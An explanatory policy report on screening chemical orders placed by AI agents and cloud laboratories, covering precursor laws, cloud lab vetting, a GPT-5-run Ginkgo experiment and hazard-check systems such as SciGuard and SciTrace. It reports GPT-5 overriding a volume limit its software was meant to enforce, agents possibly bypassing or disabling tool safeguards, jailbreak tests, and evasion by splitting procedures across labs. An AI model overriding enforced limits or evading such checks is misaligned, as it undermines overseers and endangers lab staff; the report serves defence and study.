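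The EU's regulation on explosives precursors is the clearest example of a customer check. It bars members of the public from acquiring restricted precursors above set concentrations, although a member state may license some purchases. A business can buy them if it shows a need connected with its trade. For each sale to a business, the supplier must ask for details of the customer's business, the intended use, and proof of identity for someone entitled to represent the customer. The supplier can skip this check if it verified the same customer within the past year and the new order doesn't differ significantly from earlier ones.

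Suppliers and online marketplaces in the EU must also have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use. This reporting duty also covers a second group of precursors, which the public may buy freely. It is a useful compromise for common products, because sellers can serve ordinary customers but must still watch for strange orders.

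In Great Britain, the Poisons Act requires members of the public to hold a Home Office licence to acquire regulated explosives precursors or regulated poisons. Sellers must check the licence and report suspicious transactions. The Act is more directly relevant to toxic chemicals than the EU regulation because it also covers poisons.

Under the Controlled Substances Act, the US Drug Enforcement Administration oversees listed chemicals, which people can use to make illegal drugs. Companies that handle them must identify their customers in regulated transactions, keep records, and report unusually large orders or uncommon methods of payment or delivery. These checks might also expose someone seeking a poison, but only if the chemical they order is listed.

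None of these laws has a separate rule for orders placed by AI agents. The laws still cover these orders, because the customer is the person or company using the agent. The EU regulation applies to online sales, and its identity check requires a person entitled to represent the customer, which an agent is not. But the supplier doesn't have to ask whether software chose the chemical or filled in the form. An agent may therefore guess the intended use from its instructions and send the supplier a fluent statement that nobody at the company has read. To prevent this, a named employee should write or approve any declaration about a controlled chemical.

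### The lapsed US programme

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk sites in the United States to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. According to Axios (2023), the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme had not returned by September 2026, when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as discontinued in *Chemical Security* (2026).

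CFATS covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. The government chose these 3,200 mainly for the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held or planned to hold. They had to meet 18 standards, in areas such as fencing, access control and cybersecurity, and allow inspections. They also had to have staff and unescorted visitors checked for links to terrorism. GAO reports that the programme was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when it ended. Companies can't replace this vetting because they don't have access to the government's watchlist.

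The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, now offers voluntary help. Its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* states that CISA can no longer require sites to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. The agency's active chemical security staff also fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA create a voluntary way to vet staff, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not agree.

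It is less clear how much security has been lost. HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, written from the agency's point of view several months after the lapse, says that more than a third of inspections had found security gaps and that hostile people have tried to get dangerous chemicals by legitimate means. CISA had an interest in defending its programme. Its officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had not assessed how ending the programme had affected security across the industry. Many companies may have kept their fences and cameras.

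The lapse probably changes little for the textile company's order, because CFATS mainly aimed to protect chemicals at the sites that held them, and the suppliers still have duties under drug and export laws. The programme matters more if stricter customer screening works, because someone who can't buy a chemical might try to steal it or get help from an employee of a company that has it.

### Why DNA orders are easier to screen

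Guerra includes screening of DNA and RNA orders in her team's strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale biological attack. The screening is meant to keep dangerous materials from attackers. The strategy also includes limits on access to information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and identify who was responsible. People who want better controls on chemical sales might use DNA and RNA screening as a model.

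A customer who orders synthetic DNA sends the supplier the sequence of letters to build. Screening software compares that sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence closely matches a gene that helps make a virus dangerous, the supplier has a specific reason to ask who the customer is and what the work is for, because relatively few people need that gene.

A chemical supplier knows exactly what it is selling, since every product has a name and a structure. But the supplier can often tell little from the structure about how a customer will use the chemical, so it has to look for evidence in who the customer is, how much they order and how they explain the purchase.

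Screening chemical orders differs from screening DNA orders in degree. A worrying DNA sequence may have a legitimate use in vaccine research, and a harmless organism can share genes with a dangerous relative. Sequence screening can also miss threats. In chemistry, Schedule 1 substances have so few peaceful uses that finding one in an order is about as informative as finding a dangerous viral gene. Checking orders against a list therefore works well for the most notorious chemicals, but less well for those with more ordinary uses.

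DNA suppliers generally build a sequence after receiving the order, so they can inspect it before making it. Chemical suppliers, by contrast, mostly sell from stock, often through distributors who deal with the final customer. The EU regulation therefore requires a supplier to tell the next business in the supply chain when a product is restricted.

In a test of DNA ordering, Operator used login details from the evaluators and reached the page for uploading a sequence on a supplier's website in all ten attempts. The task ended there, so it did not test the supplier's screening. Operator succeeded at only 1% of the wider set of biology tasks, partly because it had trouble reading long sequences from the screen. It would probably have less trouble ordering chemicals, since a product name is often enough, and current agents are far more capable than Operator was in January 2025.

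### Stricter screening and its costs

Customer screening works whatever software the customer uses, which is the best argument for strengthening it. A developer can improve its own model's refusals but can't control a rival's model or one that a user has modified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry group's paper on biology, warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete as others build equally capable models without them. It concludes that physical controls, including those on supply chains, then become especially important. The same reasoning applies to chemistry, where a supplier's refusal is equally effective whether the buyer got the idea from a model or a textbook.

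Dangerous orders are rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag orders from honest customers. As an invented example, suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and one is malicious. A check that catches 90% of malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 1,000 innocent orders, and any flagged order would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being the malicious one. If the supplier checked only the 1,000 orders for its most dangerous products, and the malicious order was among them, it would wrongly flag about ten. It is therefore better to check orders for a short, well-chosen list of chemicals than to check every order.

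The checks would burden small buyers and suppliers more than large ones. A large university has a purchasing office, safety staff and long-standing accounts with suppliers. A start-up with three chemists may have none of these, and a week's delay could hold up all its work. Independent researchers, schools and craft dyers may have honest purposes but lack the documents that suppliers expect. Small suppliers would spread the cost of trained staff and record-keeping over fewer sales. If the checks become too expensive, suppliers may stop serving small customers, which would reduce the suppliers' risk but harm research.

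The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar problem with restricting AI models to verified researchers, since checking credentials is complicated and can create barriers for legitimate users. Guerra proposes "managed access and not blanket prohibitions", with a precise definition of legitimate users. That is a good aim for chemical supply too, but defining legitimacy by employer would be a mistake, because a job at a well-known institution doesn't guarantee good intentions and people working alone can have them too. The intended use, suitable premises and relevant training are better evidence, though they take longer to check.

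Suppliers could reduce the cost of checks by verifying a customer once and reusing the result, as the EU regulation allows for a year. When AI agents place orders, it becomes more important for suppliers to notice changes in a verified customer's orders, because an agent may have made the change without anyone at the company reviewing it. A supplier could ask customers to disclose when an agent places orders and to name a person who must approve orders for controlled chemicals through a separate login that the agent can't use. A three-person laboratory might then have to approve a handful of orders a year, while its agent continued to buy gloves and filter paper without approval.

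## Who checks the customers and experiments of a cloud laboratory?

The textile company's agent could avoid dealing with chemical suppliers by sending the dye project to a cloud laboratory that buys its own chemicals. A supplier would then receive an order from an established laboratory and might never hear of the textile company. The laboratory would have to find out who the customer is and what the experiment is for.

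### From an account to a result

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta are researchers with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms control. Their paper *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025) describes how a customer uses such a laboratory. The customer first creates a profile with personal information, a company or university affiliation, and payment details. They then plan the experiment in the laboratory's software, which translates the plan into code for the machines. The ingredients can come from the laboratory's stock, from another company or from the customer, who may post samples. Robots then run the experiment. Many laboratories show the customer the data almost as it arrives, and the customer can often change the instructions during the run. At the end the customer downloads the results, and in some cases the laboratory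 ships back what it has made.

A cloud lab's software coordinates its instruments, chemical stock and robots, according to The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*. The Guardian reported that at Strateos, an early provider, magnetic conveyor belts carried samples to the right machine and robot arms loaded them.

A cloud laboratory can learn much more about an experiment than a chemical supplier can learn about an order, because the laboratory knows what the customer wants to mix, at what temperature and for how long, and can measure the product.

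| Stage | What staff or software can inspect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, affiliation, payment details, stated purpose | A false affiliation, or a real one that serves as cover |
| Coded experiment | Ingredients, amounts, steps and machine settings | The reason for the experiment |
| Materials | The laboratory's own stock; labels and paperwork on samples, or a test of their contents | A mislabelled sample that nobody tests |
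| Run | Instrument readings and every change to the instructions | A series of small changes that adds up to a different experiment |
| Results | The identity and destination of any product | What the customer does with the data |

Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a cloud laboratory can verify most of what customers say about themselves, even if it requires a business address and a university affiliation. They expect these requirements to hinder a small group more than a government, which could order through a real university. Inspecting the experiment helps when its code names a listed precursor or toxin. For other work, especially the development of new substances, they see few warning signs for a company to look for.

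Changes during a run need particular attention when the customer is an AI agent, because an agent could revise the experiment after every measurement, more often than a person is likely to. If the laboratory checks only the first version, it may run an experiment it hasn't approved.

Cloud laboratory providers say they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous, according to Softnews. In the same article, the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos doubts that this will last, because laboratories that deal only with trusted partners are also eager to find more customers. Brockmann and colleagues write only that at least some laboratories screen the types of experiment they receive. They add that American providers credit cooperation with the authorities for stronger vetting. This evidence rests largely on the companies' own accounts, which don't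 include the number of suspicious requests the companies have caught or missed.

### The 15 laboratories in RAND's survey

RAND's April 2025 survey, which identified 15 cloud laboratories, also discusses how they could help people develop or spread chemical or biological weapons, according to the summary on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page. In a November 2024 commentary, two RAND researchers had already called for robust biosecurity measures to become standard at cloud laboratories. Their call makes sense if only some laboratories screen experiments, because a customer turned away by one can try another.

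How easy that would be depends on how many of the 15 accept outside customers. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of them seem to be internal platforms that a start-up or an independent scientist couldn't use. The post names only three main commercial providers: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Strateos has been shifting towards installing its software at clients' own sites.

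The post also argues that getting started is not easy. According to the post, Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, although Taipei Times (2022) described Emerald and Strateos as laboratories that in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play". Each provider has its own programming system, and new customers have to work with its staff to adapt their experiments to the machines. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would face awkward questions in the process.

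This is one biologist's account of the market, but it is specific, and it suggests that much of today's customer screening is a side effect of price and inconvenience. Neither is a dependable safeguard, because a government or a wealthy group can pay, and providers have good reason to make their services cheaper and simpler. AI agents could also learn the programming systems, which would remove some of the conversations in which staff now get to know a customer.

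Public money may also widen access. A bill before Congress would have the National Science Foundation establish a national network of cloud laboratories, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by NSCEB, a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security. The network is meant to produce high-quality biological data and give more researchers access to automated equipment. It could also spread good screening if the foundation made common checks a condition of joining.

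The post expresses more concern about contract research organisations, companies whose human staff carry out experiments for clients. They suit unusual, small-scale work better than a cloud laboratory, which works best when repeating similar steps thousands of times. The same applies in chemistry, where making a small amount of one difficult compound is a typical contract job. Rules that covered only robotic laboratories would leave this older route open.

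### Why export controls fit poorly

Governments have tried for decades to keep weapons materials from crossing borders. They coordinate much of this work through the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants that agrees on common lists of chemicals, organisms, equipment, software and technology for which exporters need a licence. At a 2019 meeting in Paris, the group's delegates discussed what to do about cloud laboratories, where robots handle small volumes of liquid for remote customers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019).

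Suppose the textile company sends its dye project to a laboratory in another country. If the company posts a sample of a listed precursor, that is an ordinary export and may need a licence. The finished product may also need one when the laboratory sends it back. But if the laboratory uses its own chemicals, measures the dye and throws it away, only the company's instructions and the laboratory's data cross the border.

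Brockmann and colleagues review the ways export law might still apply, and each has a gap. Export controls cover goods and also technology, meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Coded instructions for a laboratory task could meet that definition but probably won't. The results could also meet it, but most come from early-stage research, which may fall under an exemption for basic science.

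Customers normally use the laboratory's software through a web browser and never receive a copy. Governments disagree about whether this access counts as an export, so the same service could need a licence in one country and not in another.

A laboratory might also be giving technical assistance, which the lists describe in terms such as training, instruction and consulting. Running a robot for a customer doesn't fit that description well, but having a scientist help design the experiment fits better. Oddly, this means that the more human attention a laboratory gives its customers, the more likely it is to need a licence.

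The most flexible rule extends export controls to unlisted items meant for weapons, but it depends on someone finding out what the customer intends. A young company with few compliance staff is poorly equipped to do that.

Export controls still matter when a laboratory ships a product. Brockmann and colleagues think that a cloud laboratory could hardly make weapons on a military scale unnoticed. They see more risk in development and testing, where the valuable result may be data. National laws on production may fit this work better, since they apply wherever a laboratory makes a controlled substance, even if the substance never leaves the building. A British cloud laboratory that made a Schedule 1 chemical for a foreign customer would need a licence to produce it, whatever the export rules said about the data.

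The laboratory's records are useful to investigators in either case, because the system logs each action with the data it produced. But the records may not be enough for a conviction. Many countries require proof that an exporter intended to break the rules, and intent is hard to show when the provider's staff had no part in the experiment. Brockmann and colleagues therefore want governments to contact laboratories early and explain their duties, partly so that a company can't later claim it didn't know about them.

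### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The most detailed public example of an AI model directing a cloud laboratory comes from biology. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had spent six months looking for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The method mixes DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria and many other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the project tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, each with 384 tiny wells. Six main rounds accounted for 29,527 of the mixtures. The best recipe made a standard glowing test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

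People set most of the limits on the work by choosing the goal, the test protein and the initial list of ingredients. Ginkgo's staff deliberately kept GPT-5 from programming the robots and wrote all of those programs themselves. They also prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. GPT-5 chose which ingredients to combine and in what amounts, then analyzed the results and proposed the next batch. It also suggested new ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available.

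The scientists contributed to the result as well as to the safety of the work. They changed the stock solutions to make the robots more accurate, and after the third round they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and a paper describing the previous record, so the large improvement that followed has several possible causes. Buntz (2026) likewise credits the headline figure to the whole team in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

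Before a plate reached the robots, software compared GPT-5's design with a fixed template. It checked the layout, the number of repeats, the control samples, whether each ingredient was in stock and whether the volumes were within limits. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), this validation was meant to ensure that the robots could physically carry out each experiment.

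A test of this kind does not check for hazards, so it would pass a toxic mixture with the right layout and volumes if the ingredients were in stock. Ginkgo's stock list was itself a safeguard, because GPT-5 could combine only what people had put on it, in reactions of about a fiftieth of a millilitre. Such a list would protect a chemistry laboratory less well, because two ordinary chemicals that are safe separately can be dangerous when mixed.

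Two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had serious design flaws that the team discovered only after running the plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. The team then tightened the software to block that error. In the other, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in each well.

An error rate below 1% is impressive for research, and neither mistake hurt anyone. But the first mistake shows that a model can get past a limit the software was supposed to enforce, without any sign of malice. The second made the volumes a thousand times too small. The opposite error would make them a thousand times too large, which could start a fire in an otherwise harmless chemistry test unless a separate limit stopped it.

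The companies disclosed little else about safety. OpenAI writes that the results may have implications for biosecurity, and that it assesses and reduces such risks through its Preparedness Framework. Neither its announcement nor the main text of the paper by Smith and colleagues describes a screen for hazardous experiments, a test of attempted misuse or a rule for stopping the model. Ginkgo may have had such controls, but a project this harmless would have had little need for them. The project also doesn't show how Ginkgo would treat an unknown customer, because OpenAI was a partner whose staff helped write the paper.

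The project tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or roughly 200 a day, which calls into question the claim that laboratories review every planned experiment. A chemist could approve the three or so plates run on an average day, but could hardly think carefully about every mixture on them. It is more realistic for people to review the permitted ingredients and amounts once, let software enforce those limits, and review again whenever the model requests something new. GPT-5's request for extra ingredients was a natural point for such a review.

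### Three ways to decide whom to trust

The most developed proposal for checking customers is modelled on banking. Banks have to verify customers' identities before opening an account and then watch for transactions that don't fit the customer. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes applying the same principle to AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. Researchers would apply for access through a university, company or hospital, which would vouch for them and lose standing if it did so carelessly. Software would screen the tool's outputs, and longer-term monitoring would look for behaviour that didn't match the researcher's stated purpose. For instance, a vaccine researcher could generate something resembling a virus protein, but the same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would prompt a review. A person would have to review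 the case before anyone lost access.

A cloud laboratory could adopt this scheme with few changes, and it would have better information than the owner of a design tool because it sees the physical experiment. Feldman and colleagues argue that restricting design tools to people with institutional backing has little downside, since almost anyone who wants to test a design needs an institution's laboratory anyway. Cloud laboratories weaken that assumption because someone who can rent a laboratory by the hour no longer needs an institution's.

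A government could easily arrange vouching for a covert programme, just as it could arrange an affiliation. Like strict supplier checks, vouching would also be hardest on honest start-ups. Feldman and colleagues propose letting institutions sponsor outsiders, which would help well-connected people more than others.

A second approach is for the whole industry to adopt the same checks. Several DNA suppliers did this in 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members now supply up to 80% of the world's commercial gene-length DNA and share a procedure for screening sequences, verifying customers and confirming what an order is for. Brockmann and colleagues suggest building on this example and note that one major cloud laboratory and several similar facilities already belong to the consortium. However, membership adds little protection for chemistry, because a request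 to make a dye or a poison usually contains no DNA to screen.

DNA screening also shows how slowly shared standards can develop. Researchers showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes decades of reactive steps by the US government and private organisations. But the three or four cloud laboratory companies could agree on a minimum standard much faster than thousands of chemical suppliers could.

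Feldman and colleagues would go further and have companies share lists of users who have lost access. This would stop a rejected customer from moving to a competitor. But one company's mistake could then shut an innocent researcher out of every laboratory, so a shared list would need a way to appeal.

The third approach, tiered access, applies stricter checks to riskier work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) suggests access restrictions, extra authorization, logging and human review for higher-risk biological work, and says developers might start with trusted users before widening access. The Forum, an industry group, warns that safeguards built into individual tools probably won't be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. A cloud laboratory should therefore keep its checks on systems that the customer's agent can't change.

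For chemistry, tiers would work best if they were based on what the customer can obtain. A new customer might use a short list of ordinary chemicals and receive only data. Sending in samples would require a verified identity and a test of what the samples contain. A named chemist at the customer and another at the laboratory would have to approve shipping any product or working with anything highly toxic. The start-up could then begin work within days, and the laboratory would spend most of its effort on the few requests that could give someone a dangerous substance.

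Tiers based on ingredients would still miss some dangerous projects. Mathew notes in *OmnyraCloud*, a prototype for screening whole laboratory procedures, that harmless-looking steps can serve a dangerous goal when combined. A customer could also split the steps between two laboratories so that neither sees the whole procedure. Shared standards would help only if the laboratories could also compare suspicious requests, which competing companies may resist because their customers pay for confidentiality.

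### Is a monitored laboratory safer than a private robot?

Providers argue that a cloud laboratory is easier to monitor than a traditional one because it keeps complete digital records. The advantage is even greater over a machine that someone controls remotely without a provider, since nobody else would necessarily know what it was making. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* mentions liquid-handling robots that cost about $16,000 and run on free software, and notes that an AI model can already help write their programs. A cloud laboratory puts a second organisation between the agent and the chemicals, with its own staff and stock and the ability to stop a run.

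Whether this makes the world safer depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. If the textile company already owns a robot and moves its work to a cloud laboratory, more people can see the work and the toxic ingredients stay with professionals. But a customer who has no equipment, and little idea how to use it, might otherwise have no laboratory, so the cloud laboratory gives them a new ability.

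Brockmann and colleagues point out that a customer currently needs practical experience to define a sensible experiment and foresee how it might fail, and that existing robots can't perform every technique. The owner of the $16,000 machine needs even more experience, because they also have to repair it. Even with these limits, a cloud laboratory could overlook small amounts of a toxic product among its many other samples.

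A cloud laboratory has a reason to check experiments for hazards even if it trusts the customer completely, because an accident could hurt its staff, though not the remote customer. The staff may also know less about the chemistry than the customer who designed the experiment, and that customer isn't there to see the mixture change colour. According to Brockmann and colleagues, cloud laboratories can't yet replace this kind of direct observation, which lets people catch mistakes early.

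Letting an AI agent run experiments is probably safer in a cloud laboratory that inspects each new kind of experiment than on a private robot that no one watches. A cloud laboratory loses most of that advantage if it accepts any paying account and checks only whether its machines can run the code, though its logs may still help investigators afterwards. Outsiders currently have few ways to tell these two kinds of cloud laboratory apart. Without revealing anything about individual customers, providers could publish how many requests they review, how many they reject and whether a person checks the changes an agent makes during a run.

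An evaluator can ask for these details before signing a contract. The evaluator should also tell the laboratory that an AI agent will send the instructions, agree on a fixed list of harmless ingredients, and arrange for the products to stay on site. If the agent then requests a chemical that isn't on the list or asks for a product to be shipped, staff will know that it has gone beyond the test.

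## Can software recognise a dangerous chemical procedure?

A fixed list of harmless ingredients is enough for a short test in a cloud laboratory. In normal use, the textile company's agent would keep proposing new molecules and mixtures, and each would need a hazard check to determine whether it is dangerous. An authorization check would not determine this, because it only establishes whether the agent has permission.

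Because an agent can propose procedures faster than a chemist can read them, developers have tried to automate hazard checks, using four main methods.

### Four kinds of hazard check

| Check | What it needs | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against a control list | A chemical's name or structure | A listed chemical with an ordinary industrial use | A dangerous chemical that isn't on the list |
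| Predicting toxicity or reactivity | A structure; for reactivity, also the rest of the mixture and the conditions | A toxic ingredient in a harmlessly small amount | A molecule unlike those the model learned from |
| Reviewing the whole procedure | Every step, amount and piece of equipment, in order | A safe procedure that leaves out routine precautions | A hazard in something the procedure doesn't mention |
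| Asking a language model to judge purpose | The request, earlier messages and facts about the user | A toxicologist's question about poisons | A plausible lie |

List matching is the fastest method and the easiest to explain to a customer. But as Li and colleagues point out, different valid strings can describe the same molecule, so the software has to convert every structure to a standard form before checking it. It also needs a rule for near matches, because similar molecules can differ greatly in toxicity. Methanol is poisonous, yet it differs from ethanol, the alcohol in wine, by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens. Flagging only exact matches lets through toxic relatives of listed chemicals, while flagging everything similar stops a lot of harmless work.

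Toxicity models learn from tested chemicals to estimate the hazards of untested ones. Toxicologists already use such predictions in regulation, for example through the OECD QSAR Toolbox, which relates a chemical's structure to its likely effects. *O-QT Assistant* (2026) presents a group of language-model agents that interpret the Toolbox's data and write a report. This could make assessments quicker and more consistent, but it wouldn't make the underlying predictions more accurate.

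To predict whether a mixture will react violently, software needs a list of everything in the vessel. It can then check the mixture against the Chemical Safety Library, a free database in which CAS, a provider of chemical information, collects reports of hazardous reactions from universities, companies and governments. The library contains only reported reactions, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that a mixture is safe.

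A review of the whole procedure can find hazards that don't come from any one ingredient. Suppose the company's dye reaction gives off heat, which escapes easily through the walls of a small tube. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the wall area, so the reaction may produce heat faster than the vessel can lose it. A check of only the ingredients and temperature setting would pass the larger batch, because neither has changed.

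A language model can also take into account why someone wants a chemical. A highly toxic substance may be a normal ingredient for an insecticide manufacturer, for example. But usually the model's only evidence of the purpose is what the user says.

### SciGuard, step by step

*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, the best-documented system that combines several of these methods. Users must send their requests to SciGuard rather than call scientific software directly, and a language model in SciGuard decides which tools to use and what to tell the user.

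In a harmless example from He and colleagues, a user asks SciGuard whether aspirin can pass from the blood into the brain. SciGuard first combines the question with standing instructions, which include safety principles, guidelines and examples. It can add relevant passages from a collection of laws and regulations, as well as information from chemical databases. The language model then writes a plan to look up aspirin's structure, evaluate its safety, run a model that predicts whether it enters the brain, and write an answer.

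SciGuard carries out the plan one tool at a time and returns each result to the language model, which can change the remaining steps. Its tools include models that predict properties such as acute toxicity, explosiveness and corrosiveness. If the safety evaluation finds a serious hazard, SciGuard can skip later tools or refuse to answer. The user sees only the final response, because intermediate results could be misleading or misused. The system can log every step for a later audit.

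He et al. report that SciGuard typically adds one or two seconds to a simple question and two to five seconds for each tool it calls. This delay is negligible beside a reaction that runs overnight, so it is no reason for a laboratory to skip such a check.

### What SciGuard's perfect score measured

To test SciGuard, He and colleagues wrote 432 risky queries. Of these, 177 described a harmful aim without naming a substance, and 255 named a hazardous chemical or biological agent. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 5. SciGuard, running on GPT-4, averaged 5.00, compared with 4.89 for GPT-4 alone.

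A small difference in the average can hide a few very bad answers. Across 432 queries, an average of 4.89 means a loss of about 48 points, which could come from 12 answers with the worst possible score or from 48 slightly doubtful answers that lost one point each. Even if none of the 432 answers was harmful, the true failure rate on similar queries could be as high as about 0.7%, using the standard 95% upper limit for a test without failures.

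A system that refused everything would also score 5.00, so He and colleagues added 115 benign queries and graded the answers for helpfulness. SciGuard averaged 4.7 and GPT-4 alone 4.4. None of SciGuard's answers received the lowest grade, which covers refusals, so it apparently refused none of them. This is a good result, but the queries covered common topics in chemistry and biology. A toxicologist's legitimate question about a nerve agent would be a much harder test of false alarms.

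The same version of GPT-4 powered SciGuard and graded its answers, so both could make the same mistakes. Three people checked a sample of 60 grades and broadly agreed with them, but none of the 60 answers came from SciGuard.

Other results suggest that some parts of SciGuard help more than others. It answered 84% of 70 questions about law correctly, compared with 64% without the ability to retrieve legal texts, so retrieval seems valuable for checks that depend on current rules. On 60 prompts that combined jailbreaks with risky instructions, SciGuard scored 5.00, but so did GPT-4 with a short reminder to behave responsibly. SciGuard scored only 3.43 when it ran on Mixtral, so its elaborate structure could not make up for a weaker underlying model.

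He and colleagues also used the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Google DeepMind used in its own tests. This time, the instructions were to guess at random whenever a question might involve dangerous information. GPT-4 got 69% right and SciGuard 43%. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing every time would score about 25%. SciGuard therefore probably treated many of the questions as hazardous, but far from all. Some may have been harmless enough to answer, but the result is still less impressive than the perfect score on requests that mostly sounded malicious.

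All these tests measured responses to text. He and colleagues did not test whether SciGuard prevents accidents when given real laboratory procedures. They acknowledge that users may give it incomplete or deceptive information, and that it may restrict safe substances or overlook hazardous ones.

### ChemCrow and El Agente Seguro

ChemCrow had a simpler safeguard in 2023, which *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes as a safety tool that reviewed users' queries to keep the agent from making hazardous chemicals in response to a malicious command. This was a sensible early step because it put a check inside an agent that could plan syntheses. But a query contains much less information than a finished procedure, and an innocent query can lead to a dangerous plan.

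He et al. ran ChemCrow through the same tests as SciGuard. It averaged 4.92 on the risky queries and 4.88 on the jailbreaks, only slightly behind SciGuard. About 5% of its answers to benign queries received the lowest grade for helpfulness. It answered 44% of the questions about chemical-weapons law correctly, compared with 78% for plain GPT-4. Judging by the published percentages, there were only nine such questions, of which ChemCrow got four right, GPT-4 seven and SciGuard all nine.

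El Agente Seguro is much newer. Kang, Leong and colleagues posted it as a preprint in June 2026, with the subtitle "An agent for chemical safety". Several of its authors also worked on a system for controlling laboratory instruments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) cites El Agente Seguro among work on safety controls for self-driving laboratories. It shows that some specialists in laboratory automation now treat chemical safety as a job for a dedicated agent. Ranking it against SciGuard would be premature without scores on the same tests, and a fair comparison would have to include false alarms on legitimate but hazardous work.

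### Refusing to help and noticing a hazard

A model can make two different mistakes with a dangerous procedure. It can help someone who obviously wants to poison people, or it can fail to warn an honest chemist that a mixture may explode. Coscientist made the first mistake when it failed to refuse some misuse prompts. The questionable solvent that chemists had to rule out in OpenAI's project with Molecule.one is closer to the second.

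A model should refuse to help the poisoner, but refusing the honest chemist would be unhelpful and possibly dangerous, because the chemist may go ahead without a warning. A benchmark that rewards refusals could therefore give a high score to a model that is poor at preventing accidents.

*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) covers some of each problem. It asks models about the properties of chemicals, whether particular uses are legal, and how to synthesise substances. The questions about properties test knowledge that could prevent an accident, while those about synthesis mainly test whether a model gives help that it should withhold. The benchmark has more than 30,000 samples, according to Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*. In a version of their review updated to September 2026, they still treat it as a preprint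 without peer review. The ten models in its published experiments, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are all more than two years old, so their scores are little evidence of how current models would perform.

LabSafety Bench, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, concentrates on accidents. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, with 3,128 open-ended questions based on the scenarios. Models have to identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. The paper concludes that models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work, and warns that their apparent understanding may lead researchers to trust them too much. Gaulin's *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, apparently the journal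 version of this work, that found the same weaknesses in leading models.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safer self-driving laboratories, also reports significant failures on LabSafety Bench. It cites that benchmark and SOSBench as evidence that models can write a valid instruction without knowing whether it is physically safe. For example, a command to heat a sealed vessel may be valid code even though carrying it out could be dangerous. These results predate the leading models of autumn 2026, which may well do better. But a model would need to do extremely well before a laboratory could rely on it alone, because even a 1% rate of missed hazards adds up over thousands of experiments.

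### Why ordinary steps are harder to judge

Software can identify a notorious poison requested by name with a single lookup, but checking ingredients one by one may miss a dangerous procedure that uses ten ordinary ones. Ten ingredients form 45 possible pairs, and a pair may be dangerous only at a certain temperature or when combined in a certain order. Some hazards involve three or more ingredients.

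A procedure may not name its most dangerous substance, because that substance forms partway through. Software then has to predict what each step produces and use that prediction as the starting point for the next. If, for illustration, it predicted each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every step of a ten-step procedure right about 35% of the time.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a check on the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. In one example, an agent searches the literature, plans a synthesis and simulates a reaction. *SafeScientist*, an existing system that monitors prompts, cooperation between agents and tool use, passes each call as normal scientific work. SciTrace examines the three calls together, recognises a route towards a Schedule 1 chemical, and blocks the agent.

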